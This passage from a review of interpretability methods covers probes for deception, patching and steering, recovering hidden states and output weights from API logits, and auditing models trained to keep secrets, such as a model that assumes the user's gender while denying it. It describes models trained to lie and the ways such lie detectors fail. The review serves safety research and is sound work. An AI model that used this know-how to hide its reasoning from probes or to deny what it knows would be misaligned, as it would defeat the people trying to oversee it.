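These results are good evidence that a measured rotation is no reason to discard a probe. They may not extend to probes for deception, because whether an answer is a lie depends partly on the model, while whether a request is harmful depends on the request, which is identical for both models. Ying and colleagues found that further training weakened the link between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. Tsatsos covers four base models from two families and one distillation recipe, so other kinds of training could have larger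 effects.

### What the labels measure

A probe's labels limit what it can measure, and for deception the labels usually come from the prompt. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the honest and deceptive training examples contain identical answers after different instructions. The probes scored up to 0.992 on a new dataset that also defines deception by the prompt, but at most 0.706 on role-play, where the deception is in what the model writes.

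Natarajan and colleagues interpret the importance of the instruction pair as evidence that their probes detect an intent to deceive. That is possible, but we would see the same result if the probes detected the instruction itself. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree. If a model lies in a share $d_h$ of its answers after an honest instruction and $d_d$ after a deceptive one, and the two are equally common, then "the instruction was deceptive" matches "the model lied" in a share

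$$\tfrac12\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

of cases where telling the truth goes against the deceptive instruction. With $d_h = 0.05$ and $d_d = 0.65$, the labels match only 80 per cent of the time. Jayabahu also inserted responses that gave no answer at all, so they could not be lies, and probes could still tell which instruction had come before them.

Even when everyone agrees on the prompt and the response, the right label can depend on the definition. Take a model with a flat-earther persona:

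| Basis for the label | "The Earth is flat" | "The Earth is round" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt asks for deception | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| What the prompt leads the user to expect (Ying and colleagues) | Honest | Lie |
| What the model says as an ordinary assistant (von Klinski and colleagues) | Lie | Honest |

Von Klinski and colleagues call the last of these the model's default belief, and they checked it by asking each question five times without a persona. They chose this definition because a false answer can mislead a user whatever state produced it. A probe that scored perfectly under this definition would get everything wrong under Ying and colleagues' definition in the same situation. The two papers' successful probes may therefore be detecting different things, although both papers describe them as truth or lie probes.

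Labels for correctness have a similar problem. Stacey and colleagues trained probes on long answers labeled by a language model judge, then tested them against an automatic measure of factual consistency. Even on familiar datasets, the prediction-rejection ratio was −0.08, compared with 0.39 for probes trained with the automatic measure. For these answers, the two measures of correctness seem to have little in common.

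According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), earlier benchmarks also often confuse deception with ignorance. Researchers can largely avoid this by keeping only the questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, as Cooney, Africa and Irving did for one of their datasets in *Did you lie?* (2026). They note that this doesn't solve the problem of role-play, which might change what the model treats as true for the length of the conversation.

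Smith and colleagues are more worried about models that researchers have trained to lie. Such a model may have changed what it represents as true, or it may have learned only a reflex, like the model that lied to users called Alice. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to deny. This supports Smith and colleagues' concern about labels and makes the successes and failures of earlier detectors hard to interpret.

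To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the relevant belief. One type of model assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers also checked that this assumption affected other tasks. For example, such a model used the feminine form when it translated a first-person sentence into French. On these tests, one version acted on the assumed gender 78 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent.

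A standard instruction-pair probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on lies that came from a prompt, but 0.75 on these trained lies. A follow-up probe, which uses the activations after the question "Did you lie?", dropped from 0.87 to 0.75. The two drops seem to have different causes. When the researchers produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, the instruction-pair probe still did badly, so it apparently does not detect that kind of lie well. The follow-up probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on the prompted version, which suggests that training had changed something it relied on.

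These labels are probably the best available for trained lies, but the method limits which lies researchers can study. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, they must first detect the belief, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set therefore can't include lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning or behaviour, so the scores don't measure how well the probes would detect them.

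## Changing activations to test whether the decoded state is used

A probe can be accurate on familiar and new data while decoding information that later layers don't use. To test this, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. The results are easy to misread, partly because the edited activation may be one the model would never produce by itself.

### Three ways to change an activation

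Suppose a model has processed the words "The key" and has to choose between "is" and "are". At some layer, its activation has only three numbers, $(a, b, c)$. After a plural subject $a$ is 1, and after a singular one it is −1. The second number, $b$, is a copy of $a$, and $c$ is something unrelated that equals 0.5 here. The later layers ignore $b$ and $c$ and compute

$$D = \text{logit(are)} - \text{logit(is)} = 2a.$$

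For "The key", the activation is (−1, −1, 0.5), so $D$ is −2 and the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". For "The keys", the activation is (1, 1, 0.5), and "are" gets the higher probability. A probe on $a$ and a probe on $b$ would both be perfectly accurate.

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on "The keys" and saves the activation at one layer, then runs the model on "The key", overwrites all or part of the activation at the same layer with the saved values, and runs the remaining layers.

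Ablation removes something. To remove a direction $w$, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Steering instead adds a direction $v$ to the activations, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average activations of two groups, which is (2, 2, 0) here.

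| Change made while the model processes "The key" | New activation | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 0.5) | −2 |
| Patch $a$ from "The keys" | (1, −1, 0.5) | 2 |
| Patch $b$ from "The keys" | (−1, 1, 0.5) | −2 |
| Remove the direction of $a$ | (0, −1, 0.5) | 0 |
| Remove the direction of $b$ | (−1, 0, 0.5) | −2 |
| Steer with $\alpha = 1$ | (1, 1, 0.5) | 2 |
| Steer with $\alpha = 5$ | (9, 9, 0.5) | 18 |

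This model causally uses $a$, while $b$ is only decodable. Nobody knows the formula for $D$ in a real model, so researchers have to infer which variables $D$ depends on from results like these.

A probe might also give $a$ and $b$ equal weight. Removing its direction, (1, 1, 0), leaves (0, 0, 0.5) and reduces $D$ to 0. The probe's direction would then pass a causal test even though half its weight is on a number that the model does not use.

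### From control tasks to amnesic probing

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which compare a probe with one trained on random labels, can't distinguish $a$ from $b$ because both encode the subject's number.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this by removing the information and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left. Repetition is necessary because one removal often leaves a copy of the information behind. If the first probe used only $b$, a second probe could still decode the number from $a$. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not necessarily correlate with the property's importance for the model's task.

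An intervention can change too little or too much. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, therefore measure completeness, which is whether the target property changed as intended, and selectivity, which is whether other properties stayed the same. They also warn that the boundary a probe learns between singular and plural may differ from the one the model uses. They instead push the activation, without using a probe, in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" relative to "is". In the three-number model, this direction is (1, 0, 0), so the method would find $a$ but not $b$. However, a push chosen to change the answer will usually change it, so its success is little evidence that the model represents grammatical number.

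### Counting squares

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching in a 12-layer vision transformer that they trained to count between one and ten black shapes. Its accuracy reached 100 per cent. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and gives each one a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole image for the final answer.

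One test uses an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy without B. In the early layers, patching B's token from the first image into the second changes the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, patching A's token has the same effect, even though A is present in both images. A's token must therefore have picked up some information about the rest of the image.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
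|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe decode the count from an object's token? | Poorly | Imprecisely | Yes, above 90% |
| Does patching an object's token change the answer? | Only if it adds or removes an object | Yes | No |
| Can a probe decode the count from CLS? | Poorly | Yes, above 90% | Yes |
| Does patching CLS change the answer? | No | No | Yes |

A researcher who used only probes would conclude that the object tokens matter most in the final layers, where they no longer affect the answer. At the output of the last layer they can't affect it, because a standard vision transformer computes its answer from CLS and has no later step that could move information there. The result is more informative one or two layers earlier, where the object tokens could still affect the answer but apparently don't.

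The middle-layer results conflict less than they first appear to, because the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, while a patch only had to change the answer by one. Patching one object's token from a three-object image into a copy with only that object raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The token seems to contain a rough signal that there are more objects, which is enough to change the answer but not to make a probe accurate.

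Patching CLS in the middle layers gave a null result that is hard to interpret. The model may not use the count there, but Huang and Chang suggest that attention may still be writing new information from the object tokens into CLS, which would replace the patched activation. They tested 20 pairs of images on a single trained model and call their account of how the count moves through it preliminary.

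### Which parts of a probe matter

A probe's direction may combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. With $d_i$ for the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ for how active it is, a probe with weights $w$ has the score

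$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Their probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in the feature affected the logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance, so the lists are related, but not closely.

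They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | |
| Features contributing most to the probe's actual scores | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
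| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The title makes the result sound worse for probes than it is. Removing the probe's whole direction changed the answers. The probe's weights alone failed to identify the important features, because a feature can be well aligned with the probe and hardly ever active. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, 16 features had almost the same effect as the whole direction.

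The advantage of the features on both lists also shrinks on new data. When the researchers chose features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the features on both lists flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, while removing the same number of features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 8.5 per cent.

This experiment may also show little about deception. In one test on 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before any intervention, so its answers depended fairly little on the statement. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. This did not make the model more honest, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

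### Readable early, influential late or never

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied when in training a property becomes decodable and when it becomes causally used. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models released with copies saved throughout training. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and Xun tested them at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000 on four kinds of simple task.

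The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards for every model size. The models' own answers took much longer to become informative. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Xun then steered each model along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. Four of the other five effects, all in the first 2,000 training steps, were negative, so steering towards the right answer made the model less likely to give it. About two of 48 comparisons would fall outside the range by chance, so the exceptions are weak evidence of a real effect.

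Xun concludes that a probe can detect an internal state well and still be useless for changing the model's behavior. That may be right, but both the successful detection and the failed intervention have other explanations.

A model at step 1,000 has learned very little. If a probe can already decode the label almost perfectly, the label may be visible in the prompt's wording, and the probe may be decoding a trace of the input unrelated to working out an answer. Probing an untrained copy of the model would test this, but the earliest checkpoint in the study is step 1,000.

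The size of the added vector also makes the results hard to interpret. Xun's main comparison always added a vector of length 1. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction was 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end of training, so the added vector was about 26 times the typical size early on and less than half of it at the end. The early negative effects could come from moving the activations far outside their normal range, and the late null effects from adding too small a vector. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, which counts against the second explanation unless all those strengths were small compared with the whole activation.

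A repeat on two sizes of another open model, OLMo-2, gave results in the same direction but weaker.

### Writing the right answer back

The most encouraging results come from cases where models make errors. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word (a pair might be "pilot: wait"), followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs were new each time, so a model couldn't know the answer from its training.

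When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe still decoded the right word about 32 per cent of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5 per cent for picking one of the eight listed words at random. To check that the probe wasn't just decoding which words were in the list, Ravulapalli and colleagues changed the question but not the list. In nearly every model, the probe's answer tended to change too.

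They then used the probe to correct the model, in a version with six pairs and a longer distraction. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they steered from the model's answer towards the probe's:

$$\tilde h = h + 0.5\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{model}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{model}} \rVert},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for that answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 17 percentage points on average. For comparison, they also steered in random directions and towards the answer they knew to be correct.

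| Model | Accuracy before and after | Errors repaired, probe's answer | Errors repaired, correct answer | Errors repaired, random direction | Right answers kept, probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% → 75% | 67% | 94% | 8% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% → 69% | 65% | 88% | 7% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% → 76% | 63% | 96% | 3% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% → 47% | 29% | 54% | 6% | 79% |
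| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% → 42% | 31% | 94% | 5% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% → 29% | 10% | 18% | 2% | 86% |

The other two models were already right almost nine times in ten and gained little.

Steering towards the correct answer shows why the method sometimes fails. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it repaired nearly every error, so the failures came from the probe, which often decoded the wrong word. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B it repaired only 18 per cent, so activations at that layer had little influence over the output. The same problem appeared in a second implementation that used a fixed layer, where steering towards the probe's answer repaired up to 59 per cent of errors in Pythia models but at most 19 per cent in four small models from other families.

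These results show that changing the activations at the chosen layer can change the answer, and that the probe's guess is often better than the model's. They don't show that the faint trace of the right answer decoded by the probe has any influence without steering. Adding a vector half as long as the activation can make the model give an answer whether or not it already had any trace of that answer. This seems to have happened in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where steering towards the correct answer succeeded three times as often as steering towards the probe's answer.

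Ravulapalli and colleagues and Xun both tested Pythia-6.9B and got nearly opposite results, but they used different tasks and different interventions. Ravulapalli and colleagues chose the layer for each model by how well the probe did on the model's errors, used a different direction for each pair of answers, and scaled the push to the size of the activation. Xun used one direction per task and checkpoint, and a push of fixed length. Failing to steer a model along one probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

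*Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes a similar case in models that take speech as input. A probe could decode information carried by the speaker's tone from a late layer, but the models' answers reflected only part of it. Steering along the tone direction changed the answers, and so did patching in the activation from a matching recording with a different tone. Unlike the steered activation, the patched one came from a real recording. But a late activation at the position where the model answers may already contain much of the answer, which patching would transfer along with the tone.

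### Activations the model never produces

An intervention is meant to show how the model normally works, but it may put the model in a state that never normally occurs. Suppose the formula in the three-number model has an extra term:

$$D = 2a + 4\max(0,\, b - 1.5).$$

On ordinary text, $b$ is always 1 or −1, so the new term is 0 and the model behaves as before. If a researcher raises $b$ to 3 while the model processes "The key", $D$ becomes −2 + 6 = 4, and the model prefers "are". The experiment appears to confirm that the model gets the subject's number from $b$, even though it never does so on ordinary text.

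Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use simple geometry to show how easily an edit can push activations outside their normal range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, this will happen for nearly any shape of region, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In real models, they found that activations also left their normal range under three common methods, including steering along a difference of means and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

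Many of these departures are harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ does not change the result of that step. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, as in the example with $b$.

To test whether researchers could tell the two apart, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' behaviour didn't change. After each of about 1.4 million interventions, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see whether the result had depended on them.

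Measuring how far an edited activation is from natural ones didn't reliably identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On sentences such as "The king from Paris said that", which the model has to continue with "he" or "she", two standard distance measures detected these interventions with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46. The interventions that worked through a hidden pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

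Methods that search for an effective edit were especially vulnerable. Distributed alignment search uses optimisation to find a direction whose value can be swapped between two runs to produce a desired answer. Liu and Chen ran it on the same sentences and found that, for most types of planted pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on the pathway. This can happen because the search accepts any direction that produces the desired answer, even one that works through a pathway the model never otherwise uses.

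Their own check instead repeats the run while keeping every neuron in later layers within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, the intervention relied on unusual activity. In the three-number model, this would hold the extra term at 0 and return $D$ to −2. The check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

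In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions failed this check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent failed in one setting, where the search had to avoid the directions most likely to contain the real signal. The low failure rate in the older models is fairly reassuring for simple patching there, but the check would miss many pathways of the harder kind.

Other researchers try to keep the edit realistic. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales the steering vector to the length of the change that a different prompt would cause, then tests whether it still works. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) replaces the straight line between two activations with a path through the region where natural activations lie. If a model arranged the months around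 a circle, for instance, a straight line from January to July would pass through the middle, which doesn't correspond to any month.

### Repair by later layers

Removing part of a model often does less damage than expected because later layers compensate, and some of this compensation involves no backup mechanism. Similarly, bacteria that lost an enzyme kept most of their metabolites steady.

A language model rescales its final vector to a standard size before it calculates the logits. Suppose an attention head contributes 2 of the 6 units in a token's logit, and removing the head makes the final vector 10 per cent shorter. Rescaling divides the remaining 4 units by 0.9, which gives 4.44, so the logit falls by 1.56 instead of 2 even though no other part of the model worked differently. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent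 of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers.

Another part of the recovery comes from components that normally lower the answer's logit. *The Hydra Effect* reports that late MLP layers usually reduce the logit of the model's top choice. If removing an earlier layer weakens that choice, the late layers may reduce its logit less, so it partly recovers. A researcher who measures only the final logit can't distinguish this from a spare component taking over.

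The amount of repair also depends on what replaces the missing activation. Suppose a number in the activation normally varies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Setting it to 0 moves it five units from that average, much further than it moves on real text. Setting it to 5 removes the variation and keeps the rest of the model close to its usual state. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two as different doses of the same intervention and measures how far each one takes the activation outside its normal range. An experiment with only one dose can't show whether later layers were responding to the missing information or to the unusual value that replaced it.

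### When removing something changes nothing

A null result after ablation has at least three explanations. The model may not use the information, later layers may have compensated, or the model may contain another copy of the information. Suppose the later layers in the three-number model used $a$ when it was available and $b$ otherwise. Removing either one alone would not change the answer, but removing both would.

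Patching therefore tests whether a component can be sufficient for a behaviour, by checking whether inserting it into another run changes the answer. Ablation tests whether the component is necessary, by checking whether removing it ruins the behaviour. If a model has two working copies of a component, each may be sufficient and neither necessary. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit, meaning a set of components proposed to explain a behaviour, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

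Repeating the removal, as amnesic probing does, can remove redundant copies of a property, but each repetition also removes other information that lies in the same directions and can move the activation further from anything the model normally produces. If the model's behaviour changes only after 30 directions are removed, the model may have lost its last copy of the property, or it may just be damaged. Removing 30 random directions instead gives some idea of the general damage, but the comparison is imperfect because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random directions will mostly miss the ones that matter.

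## Inferring internal state from outputs and written reasoning

Probing and patching require a model's activations, but outside users of a commercial model see only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. With enough of these probabilities, someone who knows the model's output weights can calculate its final activation vector exactly. Text alone is only statistically related to the model's internal state, and further training can weaken that relationship.

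### Working back from the logits

The last step of a language model is a matrix multiplication. Let $h$ be the final vector, after the rescaling that precedes this step, and let $W$ be a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are

$$\ell = Wh.$$

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while $h$ contains several thousand numbers, so there are far more equations than unknowns. If $W$ has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, only one $h$ fits the logits, and anyone who knows $W$ can solve for it:

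$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top \ell.$$

Here is an example with three tokens and a vector of two numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two logits are simply the two numbers in $h$, and the third is their sum.

Companies usually keep $W$ secret, and without it the logits determine $h$ only up to a linear change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $A$,

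$$Wh = (WA^{-1})(Ah),$$

so a model with output matrix $WA^{-1}$ and final vector $Ah$ would produce the same logits. In the example, a matrix with rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a vector (1, −1) also give 2, −1 and 1. Logits from more prompts can't show which version is real.

Logits can show how many numbers $h$ has. The third logit in the example always equals the sum of the first two, so the logit vectors fill only a plane, and $h$ must have two numbers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this property to estimate that $h$ in OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) presents an algorithm for recovering $W$. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, extracted a small model's whole output layer from its output tokens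 alone, again only up to an invertible change of coordinates.

Linear probing can work without the original coordinates. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the same score on $h$ as a probe with weights $(A^{-1})^\top w$ gives on $Ah$, so someone with labelled examples could train a new probe in the recovered coordinates and rank inputs just as well. But they couldn't reuse a probe trained on the real activations.

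Many commercial services return probabilities instead of logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to a shared constant. If $W$ is known, $h$ can usually still be recovered. In the example, the logarithms of the three probabilities are about −0.35, −3.35 and −1.35. The third minus the second is 2 and the third minus the first is −1, which gives $h$ again.

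Much more is lost when only text is visible. If the program always picks the token with the highest logit, it picks the first token whenever the second number in $h$ is negative and the first number is larger than the second, so the vectors (2, −1), (20, −10) and (−1, −2) would all produce the same text. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities (0.71, 0.04 and 0.26 here), a user can estimate those probabilities by repeating the prompt. After 1,000 repetitions, the estimate for the first token would usually be within 0.03 of the true probability. But most of the 100,000 tokens in a real vocabulary are so improbable that they would never appear.

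### What a few logits reveal

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied how much survives between these extremes, using models that accept images. They showed the models computer-generated pictures of three to ten objects and asked questions that required a one-word answer, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to predict various facts about the picture, giving some probes the activations and others only some of the logits for that word.

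The table shows results for Llama-3.2-11B. The first three columns of numbers are accuracies for the object in the question. The last column is the average error in predicting the number of other objects, so lower is better.

| What the probe could use | Colour | Material | Size | Number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
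| The 20 highest logits for each question | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| About 40 logits | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| About 600 logits | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Activations at the best layer | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The two logits that determine the answer contain almost no other information about the object. About 600 logits were nearly as informative as the activations, although that is still too few to solve for $h$. The row with 20 logits matters most to outside users because several commercial services reveal that many.

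Some of the colour result could come from the question, which mentions the colour when it is needed to identify the object. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separately scored the properties that the question didn't mention, and the probes still predicted them well above chance. The probes needed labelled examples from the same model. Accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 examples, though 100 were enough to beat chance.

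### Different prompts, different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard language model is almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts produce different final vectors.

The proof starts with any two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and considers the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

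$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The operations in a standard model are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $d$ is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing a single choice of weights for which the two vectors differ. With these weights, the last position copies information from the first place where the prompts differ.

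Suppose a model had a single weight, $\theta$, and one prompt gave the output $\theta$ and another gave $\theta^2$. The outputs would be equal only if $\theta$ were exactly 0 or 1, and a weight drawn at random from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly either. Training doesn't change this conclusion, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't collapse it into a set with no volume.

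Two different prompts can still produce the same final vector if someone gives two tokens exactly the same starting vector, because swapping those tokens changes nothing. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some must share a final vector.

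Such pairs would be extremely hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no matches.

They also recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2, an older open model. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so someone with the model and the activations at every position can find the first token by trying candidates until one reproduces the first activation, then find the second token the same way, and so on. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the same model and recovered between 66.9 and 97.5 per cent of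 ten-token prompts exactly, depending on how many candidates they checked. Most of their errors were common function words.

In principle, the outputs identify the prompt too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from final vectors to the full set of next-token probabilities.

None of this shows how the model uses its activations. The theorem holds for networks with random weights as well as trained ones, so it can't be evidence that a network has learned anything. In Othello, the list of moves determines whether there is a black tile on e4. An untrained network's activations identify the list of moves, so in that sense they contain the state of the board, even though the network can't play.

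Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". If a probe can't decode something that follows from the prompt, the most likely explanation is that the information is there in a form the probe can't use. But their conclusion also makes "the activations contain this information" a very weak claim, because it is true of anything that follows from the prompt. A successful linear probe is interesting because such a simple function is enough to decode the information.

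### Models with a planted secret

To test how well they can infer an internal state from text, researchers need models whose internal state they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created such models by training them to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

| Secret | How the model uses it | What an auditor had to do |
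|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word without writing it | Name the word in one guess |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Follows the instruction without revealing it | State the instruction in five guesses |
| The user's gender | Gives answers that suit that gender | Choose between male and female |

They first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked the model with a secret word to give hints about any word it chose, expecting it to keep choosing the secret one. On these tests, the trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt.

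A smaller language model then acted as the auditor, using evidence from one method at a time. Some methods used only the secret-keeping model's text. In the most successful of these, the researchers either wrote the start of a reply that led up to the secret and let the model continue it, or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Other methods used activations. One was the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from a middle layer by $W$ as though it were the final vector and lists the tokens with the highest logits. The researchers also gave the auditor the most distinctive features from a sparse autoencoder.

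The text-only methods did best for all three kinds of secret. The activation methods consistently helped the auditor too, but by less.

The activations determine the text, so they contain at least as much information, but the auditor could use the text more easily. When a model continues a sentence about its secret, its later layers turn the secret into words. The logit lens skips those layers, so the auditor has to interpret a list of tokens. A probe trained on labelled examples, or a more capable auditor, might have got more out of the same activations.

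The models' training may also have favoured the text-only methods. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to keep a secret only when it is playing the assistant, which would explain why it reveals the secret when writing as the user. A model trained more broadly in secrecy might not do this. The paper also acknowledges that the hints sometimes give away the secret word, which made it an especially easy target. The researchers did try not to favour methods that read activations. When training the models with a secret word or gender, they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation so that the secret wouldn't leave an unrealistically obvious trace in the activations.

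"Text-only" is also a slightly misleading description, because the researchers ran experiments on the models, using inputs designed to produce revealing outputs. Some of these experiments require writing part of the model's reply or making it write as the user, which many commercial services don't allow. Someone who could only read the models' ordinary conversations would probably have done much worse, especially with gender, because advice that suits a woman rarely looks suspicious.

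### What models report about inserted concepts

Another way to learn about an internal state is to ask the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this by steering two large open models. They calculated a steering vector for each of 821 concepts and added it to the activations at one layer. In the prompt, they told the model that researchers would insert a "thought" in half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

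| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an insertion (range across layers) | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept (range across layers) | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Reported an insertion when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models could sometimes detect that something had happened, but were much worse at identifying what. Their wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things whatever concept the researchers had inserted, and Qwen mostly guessed "apple". If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

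Even the correct answers may not come from introspection. Steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to mention bread in any context, so it could name the concept without detecting it. Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers stopped steering before the model began its answer, correct naming dropped sharply. When they made the model's previous message consist of the concept word, Qwen apparently took the name from that visible text, since its correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points while detection rose by at most 11.4.

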